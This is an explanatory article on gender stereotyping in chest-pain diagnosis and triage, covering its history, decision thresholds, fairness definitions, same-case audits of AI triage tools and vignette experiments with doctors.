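# Gender stereotyping in clinical decisions and its reproduction by medical AI

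## What gender stereotyping in medical decisions means and how AI advice enters care

Gender stereotyping in medicine happens when a clinician applies a general belief about women or men to an individual patient. A doctor who orders fewer tests for a woman because he thinks women's chest pain is usually anxiety has stereotyped her, whether or not she turns out to be ill. Researchers have studied this most closely in chest pain, where a wrong diagnosis can be fatal and where doctors have had different expectations of women and men for well over a century. Many people now describe their symptoms to AI systems, which developers train on records, textbooks and articles written by clinicians. If those texts contain stereotypes, the systems may reproduce them.

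### Sex, gender and stereotype

Sex refers to bodily traits such as chromosomes, hormones and anatomy, while gender refers to what a society expects of women and men and to how people understand themselves. Both matter for a heart patient. The width of her coronary arteries (the vessels that feed the heart muscle) is a matter of sex, but her habit of playing down pain, or her doctor's habit of attributing it to anxiety, is a matter of gender. Medical records rarely distinguish the two. Most list only "female" or "male", and this stated sex is also what most experimenters change to test whether sex affects a decision. Someone who reads "woman" in a case description may respond to biology, to social expectation or to both, and the experiment alone won't show which.

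A stereotype also differs from a true average difference. Meidert, Dönnges and colleagues (2023), in *Unconscious Bias among Health Professionals*, a review of 81 studies, define a stereotype as an overgeneralised and often negative view of people in a particular group. Counts of patients show that fewer women than men have narrowed coronary arteries in middle age, and that this gap shrinks as people get older. The belief that women's chest pain is usually anxiety, by contrast, is a stereotype. People apply it as readily to a 70-year-old smoker with diabetes as to a healthy woman of 30, and because it offers a harmless explanation, it gives the doctor a reason to stop looking.

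A stereotype can grow out of a true group average. Meidert and colleagues point to medical teaching, where students learn from typical examples that reflect how common a disease is in each group. A student who then assumes a patient is typical of her group may settle on a diagnosis too early and miss the right one. How much a true average should count in one woman's case depends on her pretest probability, which is the estimated chance that she has the disease before a test, and on everything else the doctor knows about her.

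### How clinicians assess chest pain

Chest pain accounts for more than 6.5 million US emergency department visits a year, about 4.7% of the total, according to the medical news site Healio's *Inaugural chest pain guideline addresses treatment gaps, promotes patient-first strategy* (2022). Only injuries account for more. Most of these patients do not have a heart problem but something else, such as a strained muscle, acid reflux or a panic attack. Staff have to identify the minority with acute coronary syndrome, a sudden reduction of blood flow to the heart. The syndrome includes heart attack and unstable angina (chest pain, caused by poor blood supply to the heart, that comes on at rest or is getting worse).

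The sorting begins with triage, in which a nurse decides how urgently each patient needs care. Many US hospitals use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a five-level scale on which 1 is most urgent and 5 least. A patient who may be having a heart attack but is otherwise stable would normally get a 2, which means she should not wait. The nurse decides this within a few minutes, mostly from the patient's presentation, meaning the symptoms and signs she arrives with. If she gets a 3 instead, she may sit in the waiting room. Researchers call a rating undertriage when it is less urgent than the patient's condition warrants or than a reference rating, such as an expert panel's.

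Staff should then attempt an electrocardiogram (ECG) within 10 minutes of arrival, according to *Chest Pain Evaluation* (2023), a summary of US guidance for family doctors. The ECG records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. One pattern, ST elevation, usually means that a clot has blocked an artery completely, and the team tries to reopen it at once. A normal ECG does not rule out a heart attack.

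A doctor also takes the history, asking what the pain feels like, where it spreads, what brings it on, and whether the patient smokes or has diabetes or high blood pressure. The laboratory measures troponin, a protein that leaks into the blood when heart muscle is damaged. The level can take hours to rise, so one low reading soon after the pain starts does not rule out heart damage. For this reason, the American College of Cardiology's *2021 AHA/ACC Chest Pain Guideline Perspectives* (2021) recommends repeated (serial) troponin tests.

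With these results the doctor estimates the patient's risk. A common tool, the HEART score, gives zero to two points each for history, ECG, age, risk factors and troponin. Sex isn't scored, but the points for history depend on how suspicious the patient's story sounds to the doctor. Low-risk patients can go home. For intermediate-risk patients, *Chest Pain Evaluation* recommends a CT scan of the coronary arteries, where available, over a stress test, in which staff watch the heart while exercise or a drug makes it work harder. High-risk patients go on to invasive coronary angiography, in which a cardiologist threads a thin tube through an artery in the wrist or groin, injects dye and looks for narrowings on X-ray, often opening them with a stent in the same session. Kumbhani (2025), in *2025 Acute Coronary Syndromes Guideline-at-a-Glance*, also lists this invasive approach as the recommended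 one for patients with confirmed acute coronary syndrome without ST elevation who are at intermediate or high risk.

Each step in care determines which patients go on to the next. The later tests produce measurements, but the early steps depend heavily on how a nurse or doctor interprets the patient's account, so beliefs about women can affect them most. A woman whose pain sounds like anxiety may never get the second troponin test that would have shown heart damage.

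Real differences in symptoms make this worse. The American College of Cardiology's summary lists chest pain as the most common symptom of acute coronary syndrome in both sexes, but adds that women more often also have nausea, palpitations and shortness of breath. Those symptoms also fit a panic attack or an upset stomach. For decades doctors called such cases "atypical" chest pain, which many took to mean that the heart was probably not the cause. In 2021, a guideline from the American Heart Association, the American College of Cardiology and five other societies replaced the term with "cardiac", "possibly cardiac" and "noncardiac". The American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* calls "atypical" misleading and discourages its use.

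When staff miss a heart attack, the muscle beyond the blockage keeps dying and is replaced by scar. The patient may go home and develop a fatal heart rhythm with nobody there to shock the heart back to normal. If she survives, a weakened heart may leave her breathless for life. In a heart attack with ST elevation, the risk of dying within a year rises with each half-hour before doctors reopen the artery. But testing everyone as much as possible would also cause harm, because angiography exposes patients to radiation and dye and can cause bleeding or, rarely, a stroke. So when men get more tests than women, women may be getting too few, men too many, or both.

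### From "pseudo-angina" to the Yentl syndrome

The idea that women's chest pain is mostly caused by nerves has been in print for more than a century. William Osler taught it to graduate students at the Johns Hopkins Hospital in his *Lectures on Angina Pectoris and Allied States*, first published in 1896. He distinguished angina pectoris, which is chest pain from a heart that gets too little blood, from "pseudo-angina". He attributed pseudo-angina mostly to hysteria and neurasthenia, two diagnoses of the time for nervous illness, and in a few cases to tobacco.

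"Pseudo-angina is an affection of women," he told the class. Twelve of his 20 cases were women, and he had seen only one woman with true angina in his life. He added that patients with pseudo-angina do not die. All 20 of his were alive, while 15 of his patients with true angina were dead. This may have been a fair description of his own practice. The pseudo-angina patients were 38 on average, an age when coronary disease is uncommon, and he was probably right about many of them. But he had no ECG, troponin test or angiogram. He sorted patients by their symptoms and how nervous they seemed, so any woman he wrongly diagnosed with pseudo-angina added to his evidence that women get the harmless kind.

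Osler's own first case shows the difficulty. Mrs. X., aged 38, had agonising chest pain that came on after exertion and exposure to the wind while walking and spread up her neck and down her arms. In later attacks she turned grey and cold, broke into a clammy sweat and felt that she could not live through it. Osler had listed the absence of such mental anguish among the features that distinguished pseudo-angina, and he remarked that she did not strike him as neurotic. He still judged the attacks to be probably pseudo-angina, citing her migraines and the swelling in her feet without signs of heart or kidney disease. She improved, and the attacks had not come back when he last had news of her, but nobody can now say what she had. A doctor today who heard the same story would order an ECG and troponin tests before reassuring her.

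The pseudo-angina label had critics even then. *Angina Pectoris and Allied States* quotes the physician Balfour, who pointed out that fatal angina could strike a girl and called talk of pseudo-angina "a mark of ignorance rather than of refinement of diagnosis". Osler also used the diagnosis for men, among them a hotel-keeper and a physician whose attacks he called hysterical. Popular accounts tend to leave this out. Montague (2026), in *'Even the test mice are male!'*, writes that Osler read the same symptoms as angina in men and pseudo-angina in women, and links this to women whose heart attacks doctors mistake for anxiety today. Osler did not divide the diagnoses so strictly by sex, though he did teach students to associate the harmless one with women. Such an association can lead to diagnostic substitution, the error of choosing a diagnosis because it is associated with the patient's sex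 and therefore giving less urgent advice.

Almost a century later, the argument moved from diagnosis to access to tests. On 25 July 1991 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published *The Yentl syndrome*, an editorial by Bernadine Healy, the first woman to direct the US National Institutes of Health. The title refers to Isaac Bashevis Singer's heroine, who disguises herself as a man to study the Talmud. Healy (1991) argued that a woman with heart disease gets the treatment a man would get once she has shown that she is as ill as he is.

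She was commenting on two studies, later summarised in *New light on the Yentl syndrome* (2000), an editorial in the *European Heart Journal*. One used hospital records from Massachusetts and Maryland and found that doctors referred women with acute coronary disease for tests and procedures less often than men. The other, *Sex differences in the management of coronary artery disease* (Steingart, Packer and colleagues, 1991), found that women with proven disease were as likely as men to have their arteries reopened or bypassed, but had been less likely to get angiography, the test that proves the disease. The obstacle therefore came before angiography. This does not establish that stereotyping caused it, since women's lower average risk could account for part of the gap.

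Bairey Merz (2011) returned to the subject twenty years later in *The Yentl syndrome is alive and well*. By then, more women than men were dying each year of ischaemic heart disease (the disease of blocked or narrowed coronary arteries) in the developed world. Because women live longer, the higher total does not mean that a woman is at higher risk than a man of the same age. Bairey Merz also observed that the gap between the sexes was widest among relatively young women, which is more relevant to missed diagnoses because these are the women Osler's students would have learned to reassure.

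### Where AI advice comes in

Patients can now get an opinion before a nurse sees them. A symptom checker is a website or app that asks set questions, usually including age and sex near the start, and returns possible conditions and advice on how soon to seek care. General chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and answer in text. Users can type whatever they like, and may state their sex or suggest it by mentioning a husband or a pregnancy.

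In the hospital, triage support software proposes an urgency level from the complaint, pulse, blood pressure and similar data. Risk scores use a patient's data to estimate a probability, such as that of a heart attack within 30 days, and some take sex as an input. Both are forms of clinical decision support, software that gives clinicians patient-specific advice when they make a decision. Note summarisers condense a long record for the next reader. They recommend nothing, but they can still affect care. If a summary keeps "anxious" and drops "pain on climbing stairs", the next doctor starts with a different impression of the patient.

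Use of these tools is growing fast. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026) found that 34% of 3,488 US adults surveyed in June 2026 had used chatbots for at least one health purpose. A quarter of all adults had used one to look for the cause of symptoms, and 15% had used one to help decide whether to see a doctor, a form of triage at home. The health research organisation KFF (2026) found that 29% of US adults turned to AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. According to the company's own count in OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), more than 300 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT health-related questions each week.

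KFF also found that 69% of the monthly users felt confident that they could tell true from false health information in AI answers. That confidence does little to help them detect stereotyping. If a chatbot tells a woman that her chest tightness sounds like stress, the answer may seem reasonable, and she cannot see what it would have told a man.

Clinicians use AI too, though mostly for paperwork. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 72% of physicians had at least one use for AI. Its headline figure of 81% also includes the 9% who were unsure what their practice offers. The share using AI to generate chart summaries rose from 12% in 2024 to 28%, and the share using it for help with diagnosis rose from 12% to 17%. When asked about patients interpreting new symptoms with AI before a visit, 40% of physicians wanted them to do so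 at least sometimes and 35% rarely or never. Many would not know that a patient had done this, since 29% reported that no patient had ever told them of using AI.

Since July 2026, OpenAI has also let US users connect their medical records to ChatGPT, which can then use past conditions and visits in its answers. This gives the model context it previously lacked, such as an earlier abnormal test. However, a doctor's past misdiagnosis of anxiety could also influence the advice a woman gets about new chest pain.

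### What each kind of study can show

Researchers can give clinicians a vignette, a written or filmed patient case, and change only the patient's stated sex. Chance aside, any difference in the answers then comes from that change, but the clinicians know they are not treating a real patient. Patient records cover real decisions and deaths, but women and men with chest pain differ in age, other illnesses and symptoms, and statistical adjustment cannot account for differences that nobody recorded. Testers of AI systems adapt the vignette method in the same-case test, which compares a system's answers to two cases identical except for stated sex. They can run it thousands of times, but an LLM may answer the same case differently each time, so they need to measure that variation first. Even a clear difference in the answers harms nobody until someone acts on it. Trials in which people receive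 AI advice and then choose what to do come closer to measuring harm, but they need very many participants to detect something as rare as a missed heart attack. Psychologists measure unconscious associations by timing how quickly people pair groups with words, but these tests are a poor substitute for studying decisions. In a review by Meidert and colleagues, 20 studies, most of them about race, combined such a test with vignettes, and seven of these found a biased association but no difference in the care that clinicians chose.

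## When a different recommendation for a woman is justified and when it is an error

A doctor who sends a man for a heart scan, but not a woman with the same symptoms, may be stereotyping her or may be right about both patients. We need a rule for when a test or treatment is worth its risks to tell which is true. The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published the classic rule in the 1970s.

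### The action threshold

Acting helps patients who have the disease and harms those who don't. Let B be the benefit to an ill patient, H the harm to a healthy one on the same scale, and p the probability that this patient is ill. On average, acting gains pB and costs (1 − p)H, so the doctor should act when

$$pB > (1-p)H, \quad\text{which rearranges to}\quad p > \frac{H}{H+B}$$

The fraction on the right is the action threshold. If missing the disease is 19 times as bad as testing a healthy person, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. If the ratio is only 17 to 3, the threshold is 15%.

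Sex does not appear in the formula, so it can matter only by changing p, B or H. Most of the argument concerns p, but tests can also work differently in women and men. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer added the option of testing before treating, which gives two thresholds. Below the testing threshold, the disease is too unlikely to justify a test. Above the test-treatment threshold, it is likely enough that the doctor should treat without testing. In between, the doctor should test.

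The testing threshold depends on the quality of the test. Suppose it detects a share Se of ill patients, correctly clears a share Sp of healthy ones, and does a small harm T to everyone who takes it. If B and H now refer to the treatment that follows a positive result, testing beats doing nothing when

$$p > \frac{(1-Sp)\,H + T}{(1-Sp)\,H + Se \cdot B}$$

With B = 100, H = 10 and T = 1, a test with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity is worthwhile when the probability of disease is above about 3%. If sensitivity and specificity both drop to 70%, the threshold rises to between 5% and 6%. A test that is less accurate in women, such as an exercise ECG, therefore has a higher threshold for them. In *New Risk Factor-Weighted Clinical Likelihood (RF-CL) in Diagnosis of Chronic Coronary Syndrome*, a study of 222 patients at a Moscow hospital, Nurutdinov, Akselrod and colleagues (2026) found that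 doctors used exercise ECGs for 45% of men and 30% of women, and considered this difference justified because the test is more accurate in men. It is justified only if the women get a better test instead, and two-thirds of the women at this hospital had a stress ultrasound.

### The same angina in a man and a woman

A man and a woman, both 55, have typical angina: tightness behind the breastbone that comes on with exertion or emotional stress and goes away with rest or nitroglycerin. The tables that European cardiologists used from 2019 give the man a 32% pretest probability of obstructive coronary disease (an artery narrowed enough to restrict blood flow, usually by at least half) and the woman 13%. The 2021 US guideline has the same two figures as upper limits, according to Guideline Central's pocket edition, *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle (free trial)*.

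Under the 2019 European rule, doctors could defer a scan below 5% and should order one above 15%, according to *Comparison of Risk Assessment Strategies Recommended by the 2019 and 2024 European Society of Cardiology Guidelines* (2026). The man clearly qualified at 32%, while the woman, at 13%, fell in the range where the doctor could decide. If 15% is treated as a strict threshold, with B = 17 and H = 3, different recommendations for the two can both be correct. Testing 100 such men gives a benefit of 32 × 17 = 544 and a harm of 68 × 3 = 204. Testing 100 such women gives a benefit of 13 × 17 = 221 and a slightly larger harm of 87 × 3 = 261. The woman's probability reaches 16% in her sixties, and she then qualifies too.

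The answer depends on the threshold. The European Society of Cardiology (ESC, 2024) now advises doctors to consider deferring further tests when the probability is 5% or below. For probabilities above 5% and up to 50%, it recommends a CT scan of the coronary arteries, according to *2024 European Society of Cardiology guidelines for the management of chronic coronary syndromes*, a Dutch statement on the guideline (Hirsch, Baur and colleagues, 2026). Probabilities of 13% and 32% would now both lead to a scan.

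But the ESC also changed how doctors estimate the probability, adding five risk factors (smoking, diabetes, high blood pressure, abnormal blood fats and a family history of heart disease) to age, sex and symptoms. About half of patients now have an estimate of 5% or below, compared with 19% under the 2019 tables, according to the ESC. In the Moscow study, the median estimate was 17% for men and 6% for women, and 29.5% of the women were at or below 5%, compared with 6% of the men. So sex still affects who gets a scan, but the cutoff is now at a lower risk.

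### When the recorded difference is not the true one

This defence of different advice holds only if the probabilities are right, and those probabilities come from past testing. If doctors test women less than men, they find less disease in women, even when women have just as much of it as men do.

In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 women with the same symptoms have the disease. Doctors test 80% of the men and 40% of the women, regardless of who is ill, and the test is always correct. The records show disease in 160 men and 80 women, or 16% and 8%. Anyone who applies a 15% threshold to these records will test the men and not the women. If doctors then cut testing to 10% of women, next year's records will show 20 ill women, or 2%, and the decision not to test women will look even more justified.

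Counting only the patients who took the test gives the correct rate of 20% for both groups in this example, but it can mislead when doctors choose whom to test. Suppose they test the 400 women who look sickest and find the disease in 120 of the 200 who are ill. The rate among tested women is now 30%, above the true rate, while the recorded rate for all women is only 12%. A higher rate among tested women can therefore be a sign that doctors demanded more evidence before testing them.

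This probably explains little of the gap between 32% and 13%, because the research behind these estimates used patients who all had a scan or an angiogram. Winther, Schmidt and colleagues (2020), in *Incorporating Coronary Calcification Into Pre-Test Assessment of the Likelihood of Coronary Artery Disease*, used data from 41,177 Danish patients, all of whom had a CT scan, to build the model that the ESC later adopted. They counted a patient as ill only if invasive angiography within 120 days confirmed the narrowing, so a woman whose doctor ignored a suspicious scan was recorded as healthy. However, other definitions of disease changed the estimates little, and the model's calibration was stable for both sexes in a trial where every patient with a suspected narrowing had angiography. The team could not include people whom doctors never referred. The danger is greater in data where "disease"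 only means that somebody wrote down a diagnosis.

Even figures from guidelines can be badly wrong. For people in their thirties with typical angina, Guideline Central's *ACC GUIDELINES Bundle (free trial)*, an older US pocket guide, listed a probability of 76% for men and 26% for women. The 2021 guideline lists at most 4% and 5%. A doctor who relied on the older table would have greatly overestimated the risk for both and assumed a large sex difference that the newer figures do not show.

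Follow-up tests can also miss disease more often in women. For patients with a 5% to 15% likelihood of coronary disease, a group that includes many women, the ESC suggests a scan for calcium in the coronary arteries. A score of zero can move the patient into the group that needs no further tests. Hirsch and colleagues point out that, among patients with obstructive disease, women have a zero score considerably more often than men. They advise doctors to consider further tests if symptoms persist, particularly in younger patients.

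### The likeliest cause and the dangerous one

The tables apply to patients with stable symptoms. The ESC tells doctors to rule out acute coronary syndrome before they use the model. A woman with new chest pain in an emergency department needs a different calculation, because how urgently she needs care depends on the chance that anything dangerous is causing the pain. The pocket guide's alternatives to angina include a tear in the aorta, a blood clot in the lung and a collapsed lung.

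Suppose, again with invented numbers, that her pain has a 50% chance of being panic, 40% of being muscle strain or reflux, 7% of being acute coronary syndrome, 2% of being a lung clot and 1% of being an aortic tear. For a man of her age the figures are 30%, 52%, 15%, 2% and 1%. Panic is the most likely cause for her but not for him, so the doctor can justifiably write a different differential diagnosis (a ranked list of possible causes) for each. Her chance of having one of the three dangerous causes is still 10%, against 18% for him. An ECG and a troponin test do almost no harm. If missing a dangerous cause is 99 times as bad as testing needlessly, the threshold for testing is 1%, and both patients are far above it. Diagnostic substitution becomes an error when the doctor treats her case as not urgent because panic is the most likely cause.

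A similar mistake can happen with stable chest pain. The ESC's model estimates the chance that a large artery is narrowed, but angina can also come from spasm or from disease of the heart's smallest vessels. In *Great debate*, Gorog (2026) lists the model's inability to detect these causes as one objection to it. They matter more for women. Nurutdinov and colleagues cite earlier research that found that about 60% of women and 30% of men with stable angina have a poor blood supply to the heart without obstructed arteries. A woman with a 5% chance of obstruction may therefore have a much higher chance that her heart is causing the pain. The ESC advises doctors to rule out all these causes with objective tests before calling chest pain non-cardiac.

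### Definitions of fairness

Researchers have several formal definitions of fair treatment, and studies that use different ones can reach opposite verdicts on the same doctor or AI system. Let x stand for everything in a case except the stated sex, and W and M for "woman" and "man". If f is the recommendation, a same-case test checks whether

$$f(x, W) = f(x, M) \quad\text{for every } x$$

The idea comes close to counterfactual fairness, which Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, defined. They call a decision fair to an individual if it would have been the same had she belonged to a different group. Formally,

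$$P(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a}(U) = y \mid X = x, A = a) = P(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a'}(U) = y \mid X = x, A = a)$$

Here A is the patient's sex, a is its actual value, and a′ is the other sex. X stands for the recorded facts, U for the unrecorded background causes, and Ŷ for the decision. *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) contrasts this definition with ones that compare whole groups.

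Kusner's definition requires more than a same-case test does. If this woman had been a man, her hormones and artery width would have been different, and perhaps also her smoking and the way she describes pain. As *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) argues, anyone who applies the definition must first choose which imagined world to compare with the real one. A same-case test avoids this choice, but it cannot show whether a different recommendation is medically justified.

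The other two definitions need to know who was actually ill. Calibration requires that patients with the same risk score s have the disease at the same rate:

$$P(\text{ill} \mid s, W) = P(\text{ill} \mid s, M)$$

Equal error rates, also called equalized odds, require a tool to flag ill women as often as ill men, and healthy women as often as healthy men:

$$P(\text{flag} \mid \text{ill}, W) = P(\text{flag} \mid \text{ill}, M)$$
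$$P(\text{flag} \mid \text{healthy}, W) = P(\text{flag} \mid \text{healthy}, M)$$

Researchers sum up same-case tests with two numbers. Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, an audit of five LLMs on emergency triage, define them essentially as follows:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{\text{pairs in which the answer changes with stated sex}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

$$\text{directional ratio} = \frac{\text{flips that leave the woman rated less urgent}}{\text{flips that leave the man rated less urgent}}$$

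If 120 of 1,000 pairs flip, 80 of them against the woman and 40 against the man, the flip rate is 12% and the directional ratio is 2. Both numbers are needed because a model that answers erratically may have a high flip rate and a ratio near 1, which makes it unreliable without disadvantaging either sex overall. Random variation also hides bias. If the noise floor is 6%, roughly 60 of the 120 flips would have happened anyway, about 30 in each direction. Removing them leaves 50 flips against the woman and 10 against the man, a ratio of 5.

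### Why the definitions conflict

When a disease is more common in men, a tool generally cannot satisfy all of these definitions. The table applies the 2019 rates to 1,000 men and 1,000 women with typical angina. The first two columns show a hypothetical tool with the same error rates for both sexes.

| | Men | Women, same error rates | Women, flag means the same as for men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 320 | 130 | 130 |
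| Ill and flagged | 256 (80%) | 104 (80%) | 104 (80%) |
| Healthy and flagged | 68 (10%) | 87 (10%) | 28 (3%) |
| Share of flagged patients who are ill | 79% | 54% | 79% |

With equal error rates, a flagged man is ill 79% of the time and a flagged woman 54%, because there are more healthy women for the tool to flag by mistake. A flag is a risk score with only two values, so this difference breaks calibration. In the last column, a flag means the same for both sexes, but the tool wrongly flags 10% of healthy men and 3% of healthy women. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved that an imperfect tool cannot avoid this conflict when disease rates differ. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for risk scores in general.

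Identical answers can conflict with calibration too. A tool that must give the 55-year-old man and woman the same score could give both about 22%, the average of his 32% and her 13%. That is too low for him and too high for her. A tool must take sex into account to give each the right number, but it then fails the same-case test. In *EQUITRIAGE*, one model was close to calibrated between the sexes yet more often rated the woman as less urgent.

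Giving men and women with the same symptoms the same recommendation does not guarantee equal error rates. For example, if 80% of ill men but only 65% of ill women had chest pain on exertion, a rule of testing everyone with that symptom would miss 20% of ill men and 35% of ill women. Separate cut-offs for each sex can make error rates more equal, which is part of the reasoning behind sex-specific troponin limits.

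These conflicts shrink as the doctor learns more about the patient. Before any test, the patient's sex is some evidence about the state of her arteries. Once a good scan has shown them, her sex adds very little information, and the same results should lead to nearly the same advice for a woman and a man.

### Identical advice or advice that follows risk

People who want identical advice for identical symptoms have good reasons to distrust the data. Kusner and colleagues were concerned that past decisions may be biased and that a model trained on them would repeat the bias. The guideline figures for patients in their thirties show how wrong an official sex difference can be. The fact that 87 women in every 100 don't have obstructed arteries also doesn't help the 13 who do. Identical treatment is easy to check too, because a tester can change the one word that gives the patient's sex without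 knowing who was ill.

Their opponents reply that identical advice can also do harm. At a 15% threshold, testing everyone with typical angina in their fifties does the women slightly more harm than good, while testing nobody leaves 32 of every 100 men with undiagnosed disease. The *BMJ* article *An evidence based approach to individualising treatment* (1995) proposed that doctors assess benefit and harm for each patient. On this view, fairness means giving the same advice to patients at the same risk. Achtari, Salihu and colleagues (2024) used that principle to test an AI model in *Gender Bias in AI's Perception of Cardiovascular Risk*. They paired women and men with the same type of chest pain and nearly the same pretest probability, which required the women to be 65.8 years old on average and the men 52.8. A tool that ignored sex would tend to rate those women as higher risk because they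 are older.

For stable chest pain, the second view seems right, provided that the probabilities come from people who all had the test and cover every cause worth finding. Even then, it justifies different recommendations only when the threshold lies between the two probabilities. If those are 13% and 32%, a 15% threshold justifies different recommendations, but a 5% threshold does not. In an emergency department, the first tests are nearly harmless and a missed diagnosis can be fatal, so the threshold is very low, and a man and a woman with the same worrying chest pain will almost always both be above it. Rating her as less urgent there is very hard to defend, even if her risk is lower than his.

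## Experiments: clinicians judging the same case as a man or as a woman

The most widely reported vignette experiment on the effect of a patient's stated sex appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in February 1999, and newspapers misread its main result.

### Referral for angiography in 720 filmed cases

In *The Effect of Race and Sex on Physicians' Recommendations for Cardiac Catheterization*, Schulman, Berlin and colleagues (1999) tested whether primary care doctors would refer a woman with chest pain for invasive angiography as readily as a man. They filmed eight actors, one for each combination of sex, race (Black or white) and age (55 or 70). The actors wore identical gowns, read the same scripts and made the same hand movements. The team also varied the kind of pain, the risk factors and the result of a stress test, for 144 cases in all. At two national medical meetings,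 720 doctors each watched one randomly assigned case. They knew the study was about clinical decisions, but not that it was about race and sex.

Each doctor estimated the chance that the patient had a badly narrowed artery and chose whether to order a stress test. The computer then showed an abnormal stress test result in every case, and the doctor gave a new estimate and decided whether to order angiography. Before the result, the average estimate was 64.1% for women and 69.2% for men. Afterwards it was 86.1% and 87.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. The estimates should converge like this when a test result replaces sex as the main evidence. Doctors recommended a stress test equally often for men and women, for 93.3% of white patients and 97.8% of Black patients of each sex.

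Doctors referred 90.6% of the men and 84.7% of the women for angiography. After adjusting for the details of the case and each doctor's own estimate of the probability of disease, Schulman and colleagues reported an odds ratio of 0.6 for women compared with men (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 0.9). The figures for Black and white patients were identical to those for women and men, respectively.

Many reporters took 0.6 to mean that doctors were 40% less likely to refer women. But the odds are the number of patients referred divided by the number not referred, and for women compared with men the calculation is

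$$\frac{84.7/15.3}{90.6/9.4} \approx \frac{5.5}{9.6} \approx 0.6$$

An odds ratio is close to a ratio of probabilities only when the event is rare, and here nearly everyone got a referral. Dividing 84.7 by 90.6 gives 0.93, so doctors were about 7% less likely to refer a woman than a man. Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch, three doctors at Dartmouth, explained this in the same journal that July. According to Dartmouth Medical School's *Dartmouth Researchers Urge Caution in Communicating Results to Public* (1999), they also objected to the assumption that more angiography always means better care.

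Their most important point was that doctors referred only Black women at a lower rate. The rate was 78.8% for Black women and 90.6% for white men, Black men and white women, according to Dartmouth Medicine's *Race in cardiac care*. With 180 cases in each group, the difference was about 21 referrals. Because these patients were both Black and women, the same 21 missing referrals counted as both an effect of sex and an effect of race. Woloshin added that most of the shortfall came from one actress, who played the older Black woman. Only two actresses played all the Black women, so the experiment cannot show whether doctors were responding to Black women as a group or to one actress's performance.

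Schulman and colleagues had reported the odds of referral by race and sex. Compared with white men, the odds ratio was 1.0 for white women and 0.4 for Black women. The confidence interval for white women ran from 0.5 to 2.1, and the lower end corresponds to a referral rate of roughly 83%. So the experiment did not find that doctors referred white women less often, but it could have missed a moderate gap. The journal's editors later accepted responsibility for the coverage, writing that "the evidence of racism and sexism in this study was overstated".

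The doctors also rated how likely each patient was to exaggerate symptoms, and their ratings did not show a belief that women exaggerate more than men. On a five-point scale, white women scored 2.05 and white men 2.04, while Black women scored 1.84 and Black men 1.79.

### Adding stress to the patient's story

Patients with chest pain often also mention a death in the family or trouble at work, and some look anxious. Gabrielle Chiaramonte, a psychologist at Weill Medical College of Cornell University, and Ronald Friend, a psychologist at Stony Brook University, tested how this affects the diagnosis. Medical Xpress' *Study reveals that signs of heart disease are attributed to stress* (2008), a research foundation's account of a conference presentation, describes their experiments. Eighty-seven internists and 143 family doctors each read one written case with many symptoms and risk factors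 for coronary disease. The patient was either a 47-year-old man or a 56-year-old woman, because at those ages their risk was the same. Half of the cases also mentioned a recent stressful event and an anxious appearance.

Without the stress, the researchers found no sign of bias. With it, the doctors' decisions were very different:

| Decision when the case mentioned stress | Woman | Man |
|---|---|---|
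| Diagnosis of coronary heart disease | 15% | 56% |
| Referral to a cardiologist | 30% | 62% |
| Heart medication | 13% | 47% |

Doctors attributed chest pain, shortness of breath and an irregular heartbeat to psychological causes when the patient was a woman, but to physical causes when the patient was a man, whether or not he was under stress. This is called diagnostic substitution. Anxiety disorders are more common in women, but that is no reason to rule out heart disease, and stress is itself a risk factor for it, as Chiaramonte pointed out.

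The woman in the experiment was nine years older than the man, so the two cases differed in more than stated sex. With 230 doctors and four versions, each version also had fewer than 60 readers, even with both groups of doctors combined. The 41-percentage-point gap in diagnosis is still too large to blame on chance, though its exact size is uncertain.

The pair had earlier given their cases to 99 first-year medical students, 82 third- and fourth-year students and 122 physician assistant students, with nearly identical results. First-year students have treated hardly anyone, so they probably had the idea before medical school. In a further experiment, 142 family doctors read about less typical heart symptoms. They were more likely to diagnose a stomach or bowel problem in the woman than in the man, whether or not the case mentioned stress or anxiety.

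### The same film in three countries

Doctors recruited at a convention booth may not be like other doctors. To avoid this problem, Bönte, von dem Knesebeck and colleagues (2008), in *Women and Men with Coronary Heart Disease in Three Countries*, drew primary care doctors at random from lists in parts of the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany. Of those they approached, 60% to 65% took part. The 384 doctors, 128 in each country and half of them women, watched a film in their own practices on a working day.

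The film showed a patient with seven signs of coronary disease, including chest pain that got worse with exertion and eased with rest. The patient also pressed a clenched fist to the breastbone, a gesture that doctors learn to associate with heart pain. Every version used the same script, but the actors differed in sex, age (55 or 75), race and social class. Each doctor saw one version and then answered questions about what to ask, test and prescribe.

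In the three countries combined, doctors mentioned coronary disease more often for men, were more certain of the diagnosis and were more likely to order tests for it. German doctors named the disease and tested for it significantly more often in men, while British and American doctors were significantly more certain of the diagnosis in men. British doctors prescribed suitable heart drugs to men more often, and British and German doctors were more likely to refer men to a specialist. In the United States, no difference in treatment was statistically significant. Doctors in all three countries gave women and men about the same amount of lifestyle advice.

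Bönte and colleagues concluded that the patient's sex mattered less in the United States, but this is uncertain. They calculated that with 128 doctors they had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 25 percentage points, such as 25% against 50%. A gap of 10 points would matter a great deal to patients, but the study could easily have missed it in one country and detected it in another.

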